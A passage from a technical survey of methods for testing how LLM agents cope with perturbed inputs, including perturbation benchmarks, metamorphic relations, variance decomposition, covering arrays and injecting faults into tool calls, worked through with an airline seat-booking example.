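*AgentPerturb* compared each model's losses with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, and the top three lost less than half as much as the rest on average. With only ten models, though, the correlation was not statistically significant on either benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4.4% and Flash lost 46.6%. Chance cannot plausibly explain Flash's fall from 88.0 to 47.0, even with one clean run per task. Since neither general capability nor robustness on another benchmark reliably predicts how well a model will handle disturbed inputs, a developer has to test it in the setting where it will be used.

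### What 30 failing agents noticed

The group then read 30 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had passed the clean task and failed the perturbed one. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining one, it identified a problem, concluded that it could not finish, and stopped without asking the user. The agent never suspected that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the answer. Other first errors included invented identifiers, faulty code, omitted requirements and reversed judgments.

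Some of these failures may be unrelated to the perturbations. The model passed seven clean Toolathlon tasks, and 20 of the 84 perturbed runs of those tasks failed. An agent with a constant 76% success rate on the seven tasks would fail about as often without any perturbation. The 13 runs that carried a corrupted value forward are good evidence of a causal link, but faulty code can occur in any run. Because the group read only failed runs, the audit also can't show whether agents that notice a problem recover from it.

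The audit includes only 10 failures from APEX-Agents, where this model's score fell by 41 points. If each run were scored only as a pass or a fail, a 41-point fall over 300 runs would mean more than 100 failures. Partial credit may account for the gap, but the paper does not explain it.

### AgentNoiseBench: noise tuned to cause failures

For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew their perturbations from logs of real conversations between users and agents. They sorted the problems they found into user noise, such as ambiguous or contradictory instructions, and tool noise, such as failed calls and incomplete or wrong results. A language model then generated the noise from a prompt they had tuned against a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, to do the most damage while leaving the task solvable. They froze this prompt and used it to test all 24 models, with four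 runs per task, on two benchmarks of customer-service and everyday tasks and on question answering with search.

The models lost 20.8% of their accuracy on average. This is close to the first *AgentPerturb* average, but the similarity means little because the tasks, models and edits all differ. Because of the tuning, the experiment falls partway between sensitivity analysis and adversarial testing, so the loss reflects performance under stress rather than in ordinary use.

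Tool noise did more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, a successor to the tau-bench customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% under user noise and to 61% under tool noise. The standard deviations across runs were 3 or 4 points, so the larger fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a garbled request from general knowledge but has no substitute for facts a tool should have returned. Contradictory instructions were the most damaging type of user noise, while ambiguous ones did little harm. Noise in the middle of a run usually hurt more than noise at the beginning or end.

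Outright tool failures were the most damaging type of tool noise, whereas obvious faults in a tool contract did less damage than subtle ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments disturb different things. An agent that notices a missing tool may find another way to do the job, but it cannot get a fact whose only source has failed, even if it notices the failure.

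Wang and colleagues report only a weak link between reasoning ability and robustness, and say that models were less robust in most scenarios with extended reasoning switched on. They attribute this to models building elaborate justifications for the noise. Their published scores do not consistently show this drop in robustness. Of the eight models or close pairs with results both with and without extended reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their τ²-bench score to tool noise with reasoning on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without.

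The study also uses a stricter oracle, under which a run succeeds only if the outcome is right and every step of the trajectory is valid.

### Metamorphic testing: when nobody knows the right answer

All of these experiments had an answer key, but many requests don't have one, or writing one would take too much work. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, needs no answer key because it compares the outputs for related inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) uses squaring as an example. A tester who doesn't know the square of a number still knows that the number and its negative have the same square, so if a program returns different results for the two, at least one is wrong.

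Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the formal definition. A metamorphic relation for a program *f* is a rule

R_i(*x*₁, …, *x*_n) ⇒ R_o(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*_n)).

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. For squaring, R_i is *x*₂ = −*x*₁ and R_o is *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the procedure in four phases. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and checks the relation. The tester writes the relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs without labelling them.

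*ReliabilityBench* compares the final state of the system, which avoids the constant false alarms that comparing the wording of two agent replies would raise. Two requests therefore form a pair if they should produce the same booking, whatever the agent says or does along the way. The airline program might have the following three relations.

| Relation | Source conversation | Follow-up conversation | What must hold |
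|---|---|---|---|
| Order of details | The customer gives the confirmation number, then the seat | The same details in the opposite order | Both final records have the same confirmation number and seat |
| Missing detail | The customer gives both at the start | The customer gives the confirmation number only when asked | The agent asks before any seat update, and the final seat and confirmation number match the source |
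| Interruption | The customer completes the seat change | The customer asks about baggage halfway through, then returns to the seat change | The confirmation number, seat and flight number all match the source |

The third relation is based on Terragni's suggestion that the order in which a system calls its agents should not change the final answer, provided the tester defines the conditions carefully. The tester starts the random number generator from the same seed in both runs, so the first flight number is the same. In the follow-up run, the harness draws a second flight number when the customer returns to the seat-booking agent, so the two records disagree almost every time. The test thus exposes a real fault in the ordinary code.

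None of the three would reveal an error the program makes consistently, such as accepting seat 99Z. The first two also need repeated runs, because the model's own choices vary.

### LLMORPH: half a million tests on older models

In 2025, Cho and colleagues ran the largest study of this method on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 191 relations for language tasks, and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. They then ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two entities are related. The models used no tools and are now several generations old, so the failure rates are out of date, but the problems with the method are still relevant.

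On average, 18% of tests violated the relation being tested, with rates from 0% to 80% across relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's later tool paper, *LLMORPH* (2025), includes an example in which GPT-4o reads that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and is asked to name features that glaciers form. It first answers "unknown", which is correct because the passage names no such feature. After the tool adds extra spaces to the text, the model answers "cirque".

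The group checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. In one case, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question unreadable. Other false alarms came from errors in comparing outputs, for instance when the software failed to recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. An agent's final state is easier to compare than free text, so tests on bookings should have fewer comparison errors, but they are just as exposed to faulty transformations.

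Because the datasets had labels, the group could compare the relations with an ordinary answer key for the source inputs.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

In 27% of tests, the model gave a wrong answer and the relation still held, usually because it made a similar mistake on both versions. In 11%, the relation failed although the source answer was correct. Labelled testing missed these failures, though many of them are probably false alarms. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of the relations, because the labels covered only the source inputs. When a change preserves the meaning, the same label applies to the follow-up, so a tester with labels could have scored both versions. Much of the gain therefore comes simply from testing a second version, which a paired perturbation experiment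 with an answer key also does.

Cho and colleagues also reran the roughly 99,000 violated tests nine more times. Of these tests, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. The group concludes that randomness is not a major concern, but 38% of the tests failed in five or fewer runs.

### Newer relations for agents

Work on agents is at an earlier stage. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agent workflows, notes that an earlier framework for language models covered single calls but not sequences of tool choices. *AgentAssay* uses metamorphic relations as one of three oracles, alongside explicit rules for behaviour and statistical comparison with earlier runs.

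De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models with eight transformations, including paraphrasing the problem, reordering its facts and moving its setting from academic to business. One transformation leaves the problem unchanged, which provides a baseline for run-to-run variability. The smallest Qwen3 model was the most stable, with 79.6% of its responses nearly unaffected, and the researchers conclude that size does not predict robustness. The evidence is modest because the test included only 19 science and mathematics problems and the models used no tools. The measure compares the text of each solution with a reference solution, so a model can be stable and wrong. The smallest Qwen3 model averaged 0.514 on similarity to the reference, while Hermes-4-70B averaged 0.667, although only 50.7% of its responses were stable.

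A much stronger test of agents varies the tool definitions. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the tools in 12 simulated domains while keeping the available actions the same. For example, the airline's update tool could appear under another name, with its two arguments swapped, or merged with the lookup tool into one whose first argument selects the action. For each version, they translated the correct sequence of calls into the new format, ran it, and checked that it produced the original actions. This is more reliable than asking a language model whether two versions are equivalent.

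Across 2,748 tasks, eleven models and up to 32 versions of the tools, success rates ranged from zero to 97%. Splitting tools into smaller ones did little harm, but merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points among the nine open models. Nesting the merged tool's arguments lowered every open model's success rate by 19 to 73 points. The success rates of two closed models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, differed by 32 points between equivalent versions, and their weaknesses differed from those of most open models. A benchmark that uses only one set of tool definitions can therefore rank models partly by how well its format suits them.

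Three of the nine kinds of rewrite make the task longer by replacing one call with several, such as opening a transaction, entering each argument separately and then committing. Each extra call is another chance to fail, so a lower score on these rewrites cannot be attributed to brittleness alone. Merging, renaming and reordering avoid this problem because they leave one call per action.

After reinforcement learning on a mixture of tool formats, a small Qwen3 model improved on the formats used in training and on new combinations of them, but not on new kinds of change. Liu and colleagues also found no reliable way to rank formats by how hard they would be for a model without running it on a sample of the actual tasks.

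## Apportioning variation among many factors

A paired experiment, such as those in *AgentPerturb*, shows what one change does while everything else stays at its baseline. In use, several things can change at once. For example, the airline might reword its agent's instructions in the same month that a supplier changes what the seat-update tool returns. Two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together because factors may interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the setting of another.

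### Two harmless changes that fail together

Suppose the instruction to check the result of every update has two possible wordings, and the tool can report the result as a sentence or as a numeric code. The agent works correctly when only one of these changes. When both change, it often mistakes the code for an error and tells the customer that the seat change failed.

| Success rate | Tool returns a sentence | Tool returns a code |
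|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New wording | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A tester who starts with the original wording and the sentence, then changes each one separately, measures 0.9 all three times and finds no effect. Repeating these runs would not help, because the failure occurs only when both are changed together.

A full factorial design runs every combination. Here the average success rate is 0.75, and the variance of the four rates is (3 × 0.15² + 0.45²)/4 = 0.0675. Averaged over both formats, the success rate is 0.90 with the original wording and 0.60 with the new wording. Each is 0.15 from the overall average, so wording alone contributes 0.15² = 0.0225. Format contributes the same amount, and the remaining 0.0225 is the interaction. Wording, format and their interaction therefore each account for a third of the variance.

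Those are shares of the variance between conditions. A single run either passes or fails, so with an average success rate of 0.75, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Differences between conditions make up 36% of that (0.0675/0.1875). The other 64% (0.12/0.1875) is run-to-run variability, calculated by averaging *p*(1 − *p*) over the four conditions.

### Morris screening

Ten factors with two versions each have 1,024 combinations. Global sensitivity analysis studies how a result varies over the whole range of such combinations, instead of around one baseline. A tester can start with Morris screening, which needs relatively few runs and finds factors that can be dropped. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) uses it on models that label names in text, and describes it as close to one-at-a-time testing but repeated along random paths.

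1. Choose a random setting for every factor and measure the result.
2. Switch one factor and measure again. The difference between its new and original versions is an elementary effect.
3. Leave that factor switched, switch another, and continue until each has changed once. A path through *p* factors takes *p* + 1 conditions.
4. Repeat from other random starting points. For each factor, calculate μ*, the mean absolute size of its elementary effects, and σ, their standard deviation.

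A large μ* means the factor affects the result for at least some settings of the other factors. For a factor with two versions, a large σ means its effect depends on the other factors. In the airline example, the new wording has an elementary effect of 0 with the sentence and −0.6 with the code, so μ* and σ are both 0.3. Ten paths through ten factors take 110 conditions.

The method was designed for computer models that give the same result every time, but agents don't. If the tester ran each condition once, chance passes and failures would raise the average μ* for wording from 0.3 to 0.42, and a third factor with no effect would average 0.24. The tester therefore has to repeat each condition before ranking the factors.

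### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices express each factor's influence as a share of the variance. Let *Y* be the result, *X*_i the setting of factor *i*, and *X*_~i the settings of all the other factors. The first-order index is

*S*_i = Var(E[*Y* | *X*_i]) / Var(*Y*),

and the total index is

*T*_i = E[Var(*Y* | *X*_~i)] / Var(*Y*) = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | *X*_~i]) / Var(*Y*).

*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) derives both indices from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a result into the variance of group averages and the average variance within groups. The first-order index *S*_i is the share of variance that factor *i* explains by itself. The total index *T*_i adds every interaction that involves the factor. With the four success rates as *Y*, wording and format each have a first-order index of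 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction between wording and format.

Using a single pass-or-fail run per condition distorts the indices. The first-order index of wording falls to 0.12 because the denominator now includes run-to-run variability. The total index rises to 0.88 because the formula assigns all of that variability to every factor. Even a factor with no effect would have a total index of 0.64. Testers can avoid this distortion by averaging repeated runs in each condition and subtracting the remaining noise.

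The indices also depend on how often each setting occurs. If the new wording and the code each appear in 10% of conversations, independently, the interaction's share of the variance between conditions rises from 33% to 82%. Together, the differences between conditions then account for only 4% of the variance in single outcomes. An analysis that weights every version equally may therefore misjudge which factors matter in the conversations the airline actually has.

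The method requires independent inputs, according to Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) reports a metric with a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48, which is impossible for independent inputs, and attributes this to a moderate correlation with another metric. Agent settings are often dependent too, since an instruction to use a tool makes sense only if the agent has that tool. Shapley values, which divide shared effects among the inputs involved, still work when inputs are dependent.

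The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Francom and Nachtsheim tested a material-strength model with ten inputs, and direct methods gave unreliable or imprecise sensitivity indices from about 1,000 evaluations. An emulator, a fast statistical model fitted to the same number of evaluations, gave indices that matched those from a direct calculation using two million. Each of their evaluations gave an exact number, but estimating an agent's success rate in one condition takes many runs.

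Researchers have hardly applied Sobol indices to LLM-based agents. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies a related index to components inside a language model's neural network. *SSRCA* (2025) applies Sobol indices to "agent-based models", which simulate many simple individuals and contain no language model. *Modular Conversational Agents for Surveys and Interviews* (2024) describes how to analyse an LLM interviewer's sensitivity to its prompts and settings, but warns that a complete analysis may be impractical.

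### Brittlebench: how much variance comes from the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues did a similar decomposition for language models. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama models and three Qwen 3 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and on coding and arithmetic problems. They varied the prompts without changing their meaning, by adding typing errors, stray characters or context such as a persona, or by paraphrasing. The models gave single responses rather than working as agents that could call tools or change records.

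For question *D* and perturbation *P*, the group splits the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)].

A model's correctness varies partly because some questions are consistently harder than others, and partly because the model gets the same question right under some perturbations and wrong under others. The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from the second source, which is the total Sobol index of the perturbation. The score was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

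These shares are upper limits, as the group acknowledges, because the group ran each prompt only once and the second part therefore includes run-to-run variability. This variability could inflate the shares considerably. If a model's success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and perturbations had no effect, its share would still be about two thirds. The group ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, so noise probably explains much less of its share.

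A share of variance also doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses. Adding very easy and very hard questions would lower the brittleness score even if the model stayed the same. Averaged over the multiple-choice sets, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be smaller at other settings.

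The choice of versions also matters. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares three prompting strategies and finds that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, contributes little variance compared with other sources. The two results are compatible because a set of prompts that includes typing errors and stray quotation marks covers a different range from three well-formed strategies.

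Romanou and colleagues also applied perturbations in pairs to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation did, and the loss depended on which perturbation came first. One perturbation rarely offset another.

### Factorial experiments on agents

Agent researchers have used factorial designs more often than Sobol indices, but if a design is balanced, readers can calculate the indices from the published success rates. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.2 agent 400 textbook theorems to translate into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. They switched three kinds of tool on and off: compiler feedback on the agent's code, search for existing definitions, and drafts from a specialised translation model. They counted a translation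 as faithful if it compiled and two language models judged it equivalent to the original.

| Other tools available | Faithful without compiler feedback | Faithful with compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Translation model | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Both | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Compiler feedback accounts for 92% of the variance between these eight conditions, search for 4%, the translation model for 0.1%, and all interactions together for 3.5%. The interaction share is small but matters to a developer, because search adds about 12 points without compiler feedback and only about one point with it.

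Differences between the eight conditions account for about 11% of the variance in single outcomes. The rest comes from differences between theorems and from run-to-run variability, and the experiment can't separate these two sources because it scored one result per theorem in each condition. The condition with no tools also used a single response instead of an agent loop, so comparisons with it measure the combined effect of the tools and the loop.

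*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the main effects explained 91.6% of the variance between combinations for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding the ten pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7% but worsened predictions for left-out combinations.

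Interactions may look unimportant in that result because much of the variance came from one component, tools. The average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them. Among agents that already had tools, the effects of other components were less predictable. Adding reflection lowered the small model's score by 0.072 in the first sweep, and by 0.040 on average over ten random seeds, but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072. On arithmetic problems, tools alone scored 0.22, tools with structured reasoning and reflection scored 0.43, and all five components scored 0.24. The larger model's result comes from one seed, and a newer commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored almost the same with any number of components. The study is therefore better evidence that interactions can reverse a component's effect than of how often this happens in current agents.

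### When the harness is one of the factors

The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, can also interact with the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that the harness has a very small main effect on safety scores, while its interaction with the choice of benchmark is 3.2 times as large. That interaction explains only 1.5% of the variance, but the choice of harness changed one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 percentage points.

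The broadest analysis is by Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who fitted variance components to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They ask how well a benchmark would rank models if the tasks and harnesses were different. On a scale from 0 to 1, with *n*_t tasks and *n*_h harnesses, the reliability of the ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/*n*_t + σ²_MH/*n*_h + σ²_E/(*n*_t *n*_h)).

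Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MT and σ²_MH are the variances of the model's interactions with task and harness, and σ²_E is everything else. The harness's main effect is absent because a harness that helps all models equally doesn't change their order. Adding tasks shrinks every term in the denominator that contains *n*_t but doesn't change σ²_MH/*n*_h. If σ²_M and σ²_MH were equal, the ratio for a benchmark with one harness couldn't exceed 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark had. A second harness would raise the limit to 0.67.

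Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.1. Most of these benchmarks had only two or three harnesses, so estimates of the harness terms are uncertain. Few combinations of model, harness and task ran more than once, so σ²_E mixes the three-way interaction with run-to-run variability.

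*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows why repeated runs matter. In its small customer-service experiment, changing the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference half as large. The scores correspond to 15 tasks, so the two Claude runs differed by only two successes.

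Some factors are hard to vary separately. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) lengthened the chain of steps that must happen in order while keeping the total at eight steps. This also reduced the number of valid orders from 40,320 to one, so either change could explain a difference in success. In the same study, a small language model completed none of its 256 tasks, which left no variance to apportion.

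Anand and colleagues also ran a fractional factorial experiment, which tests only a chosen subset of the factor combinations. This takes fewer runs, but the design cannot distinguish certain effects from one another, a problem called aliasing. They used 16 runs with one model and treat the result as descriptive only.

### Covering arrays: every pair in six runs

A tester who only wants to find a failing combination, not measure each factor's share, can use far fewer conditions. A pairwise covering array is a set of conditions in which every pair of factors takes every combination of its settings at least once. For ten factors with two versions each, six conditions are enough. In the table, 0 is the original version and 1 is the new one.

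| Condition | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each factor has its new version in three of the last five conditions, and no two factors have the same three. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so every pair of factors is new together in at least one condition. Because the sets differ, each factor in a pair is also new in some condition where the other is original. Both are original in the first condition. If A is the wording and F the tool's format, condition 2 contains the combination that one-at-a-time testing missed.

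A failure in condition 2 does not identify the cause, because the condition contains 45 pairs of settings. The tester has to rule out pairs that also occur in successful conditions, then run further tests on the rest.

### How many factors does a failure need?

Covering arrays rely on the assumption that failures are caused by combinations of only a few factors. Fault reports from ordinary software support this assumption. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which tests of all pairs could detect over 70% of faults, and tests of all triples about 90%.

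Evidence from machine learning is more limited. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung et al., 2026) used tests with one or two perturbations to predict how image and text classifiers would perform under three or four. Its estimates of overall accuracy were off by less than 7%, with 60–80% fewer model runs. However, an estimate of overall accuracy can be close even when the prediction for one rare combination is badly wrong. Also, unlike agents, classifiers do not carry mistakes from step to step.

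Factorial experiments on agents give mixed evidence about whether three-way interactions matter. In the Lean experiment, the three-way interaction accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance between conditions. Liu found a possible three-way benefit from tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352. Pan and colleagues describe a plausible failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician accepts it. Preventing any one of these steps would avoid the error. The six-condition array could miss such a failure because, for 30 of the 120 possible trios of factors, it never tests all three new versions together.

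### The cost of repeating each condition

Running each of the six conditions once is enough only if a condition always gives the same result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in every condition has a 47% chance of failing at least one of the six runs. If one condition contained a harmful pair that lowered success to 30%, the pair would still go undetected 30% of the time.

Ten runs per condition would solve this problem in the airline example. If the tester flags any condition with five or fewer successes, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the array is about 1%, and the chance of missing a given condition with a 30% success rate is about 5%. The array would take 60 runs, compared with 10,240 for all 1,024 combinations.

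Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Detecting a ten-point fall from 80% on one task takes roughly 290 runs per condition, or 1,740 runs for the array. Running all 1,024 combinations 290 times each would take about 297,000 runs, although a tester who only wanted the average effect of each factor could pool runs across combinations and use far fewer.

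## Injecting faults into tools and messages

Most of the changes described so far, such as a reworded request or a merged tool, are made before the agent starts work. In fault injection, the tester causes a failure during the run and records what the agent does next. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, and some companies cause controlled failures in live services to find weaknesses before customers do. Such tests usually measure recovery. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) also measures whether the agent notices the failure, using what it writes afterwards.

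### What an injector does

An injector is ordinary code that sits between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, which works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. It receives the agent's calls in place of the real tool server, so neither the agent nor the tools need changes. For each call, it reads the tool name and arguments, determines whether to inject a fault, forwards or alters the exchange, and writes a log entry.

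An injector that acts before forwarding the call can return an error without running the tool, so the booking doesn't change. If it acts on the response instead, the tool runs normally and only the agent's view of the result changes. *ReliabilityBench* uses both methods. It draws a random number for each call to decide whether to inject a fault and which type. For faults that a retry can fix, it returns an error message and doesn't run the tool. For the rest, it runs the tool and alters the response.

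The tester also chooses when the fault occurs, how long it lasts and how likely it is. Kraishan's injector fires once per run, no earlier than the call whose number is half the number of user messages. Because one message can lead to several calls, the median fault came at the third of about seven calls. In MCP-Injector, a permanent fault recurs on every matching call, a transient fault affects a single call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

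Injecting faults with a fixed probability per call gives longer tasks more faults. At *ReliabilityBench*'s medium setting of 17.5%, an agent that makes two calls meets at least one fault in 32% of runs, and one that makes five calls does so in 62%. The seat change needs only one call to the update tool, so that call would have no fault in more than four in five runs. Even if the fault made an otherwise perfect agent fail half the time, its success rate would drop by less than nine percentage points. A tester who wants to know how the agent handles a failed seat update should therefore inject the fault into that call in every run.

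### Three faults in the seat-update tool

Suppose the customer with confirmation number ABC123 asks for seat 12C, and the agent calls the update tool with the right values.

| Fault | What the agent receives | The booking | What a correct agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout before the tool runs | A timeout error | Unchanged | Tries again, or says that the change is unconfirmed |
| Timeout after the tool runs | The same timeout error | Seat 12C | The same |
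| Renamed argument | An error rejecting the argument | Unchanged | Corrects the call if the error gives the new name, and otherwise reports that it can't make the change |
| False success | The usual success message | Unchanged | Reads the booking back before confirming, if it can |

The agent can't tell the two timeouts apart. Retrying is safe here because storing 12C twice leaves the same seat in the record. But if the tool also charged a seat fee, a retry could charge the customer twice.

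*AgentPerturb* edits tool descriptions before the run. Renaming the argument instead leaves the description unchanged, but the tool no longer accepts calls that follow it.

False success is a silent fault, and the airline program has no tool for reading a booking, so no agent could detect it. The test would expose a gap in the program but provide no evidence about the model.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

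*ReliabilityBench* tested fault types separately on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and e-commerce, with 80 runs per type. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults, and 93.75% with rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests. The paper concludes that rate limits do the most damage. However, agents failed only one run with timeouts and five with rate limits. If both faults were equally harmful, six failures would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

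Kraishan used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments include file systems, trading and travel booking. The study tested two models from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The injected faults were a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument and a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. A language model that wasn't told whether there had been a fault judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its verdicts matched a human coder's in 86% of 92 sampled trials.

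The fault never fired in 226 of the 1,920 trials, and Kraishan excluded these from the analysis, leaving 1,694.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Timeouts and wrong values are the most informative faults to compare because both occurred at the same median step. Agents reacted to 92% of timeouts and 59% of wrong values. They also reported problems in 27% of the fault-free runs where the tool call succeeded, so some reactions to wrong values may be false alarms.

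Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Without the repeated fault-free runs, three faults that looked harmless would have appeared to cause failures in about 40% of trials.

Kraishan points out that the similar recovery rates for timeouts and wrong values are less reassuring than they appear, because the final state doesn't include what the agent told the user. If the airline's lookup tool returned too high a baggage limit and the agent repeated it, the booking would be correct, but the customer could arrive with an overweight bag.

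The missing-tool result is also hard to interpret. The paper says calls after the fault behave normally, but also that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. The missing tool came from the reference solution, so if it stayed unavailable, some tasks may have been impossible to finish.

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. The two groups' recovery rates did not differ reliably. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs and the difference was clearest in the Qwen pair. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check every tool result, but this made no measurable difference.

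### A fault mix from 1,774 repositories

Testers usually choose the mix of faults themselves, but Iannillo and colleagues based theirs on problems that developers had reported in 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers. GPT-4o sorted 57,240 discussion threads by failure type and persistence, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and 10% are delays or missing responses. About 91% of all faults in the mix are permanent.

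These shares come from bug reports, so they don't measure how often tools fail in use. People are less likely to report a brief outage that clears by itself than a bug that recurs every time. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mix a stress profile.

The study tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent programs on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times without the injector, three times with an inactive injector, and three times with faults, 1,350 runs in all. The runs with an inactive injector confirmed that adding the injector did not itself affect the results.

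Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score, as rated by a language-model judge, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a 60% loss. Yet 93% of the runs still finished, so an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the loss. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit from size.

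The three agent programs also scored differently, but one had an average of 8.6 faults injected per run, while the others had 2.3 and 1.8. Programs that make more calls give more opportunities for injection. The lower scores of the program with the most faults may therefore reflect the number of faults as well as weaker error handling.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about brief faults, because only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent. A permanent fault is counted each time the agent calls the affected tool, and the injector's rule for intermittent faults made them fire far less often than expected from the bug reports.

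### Retries that repeat an action

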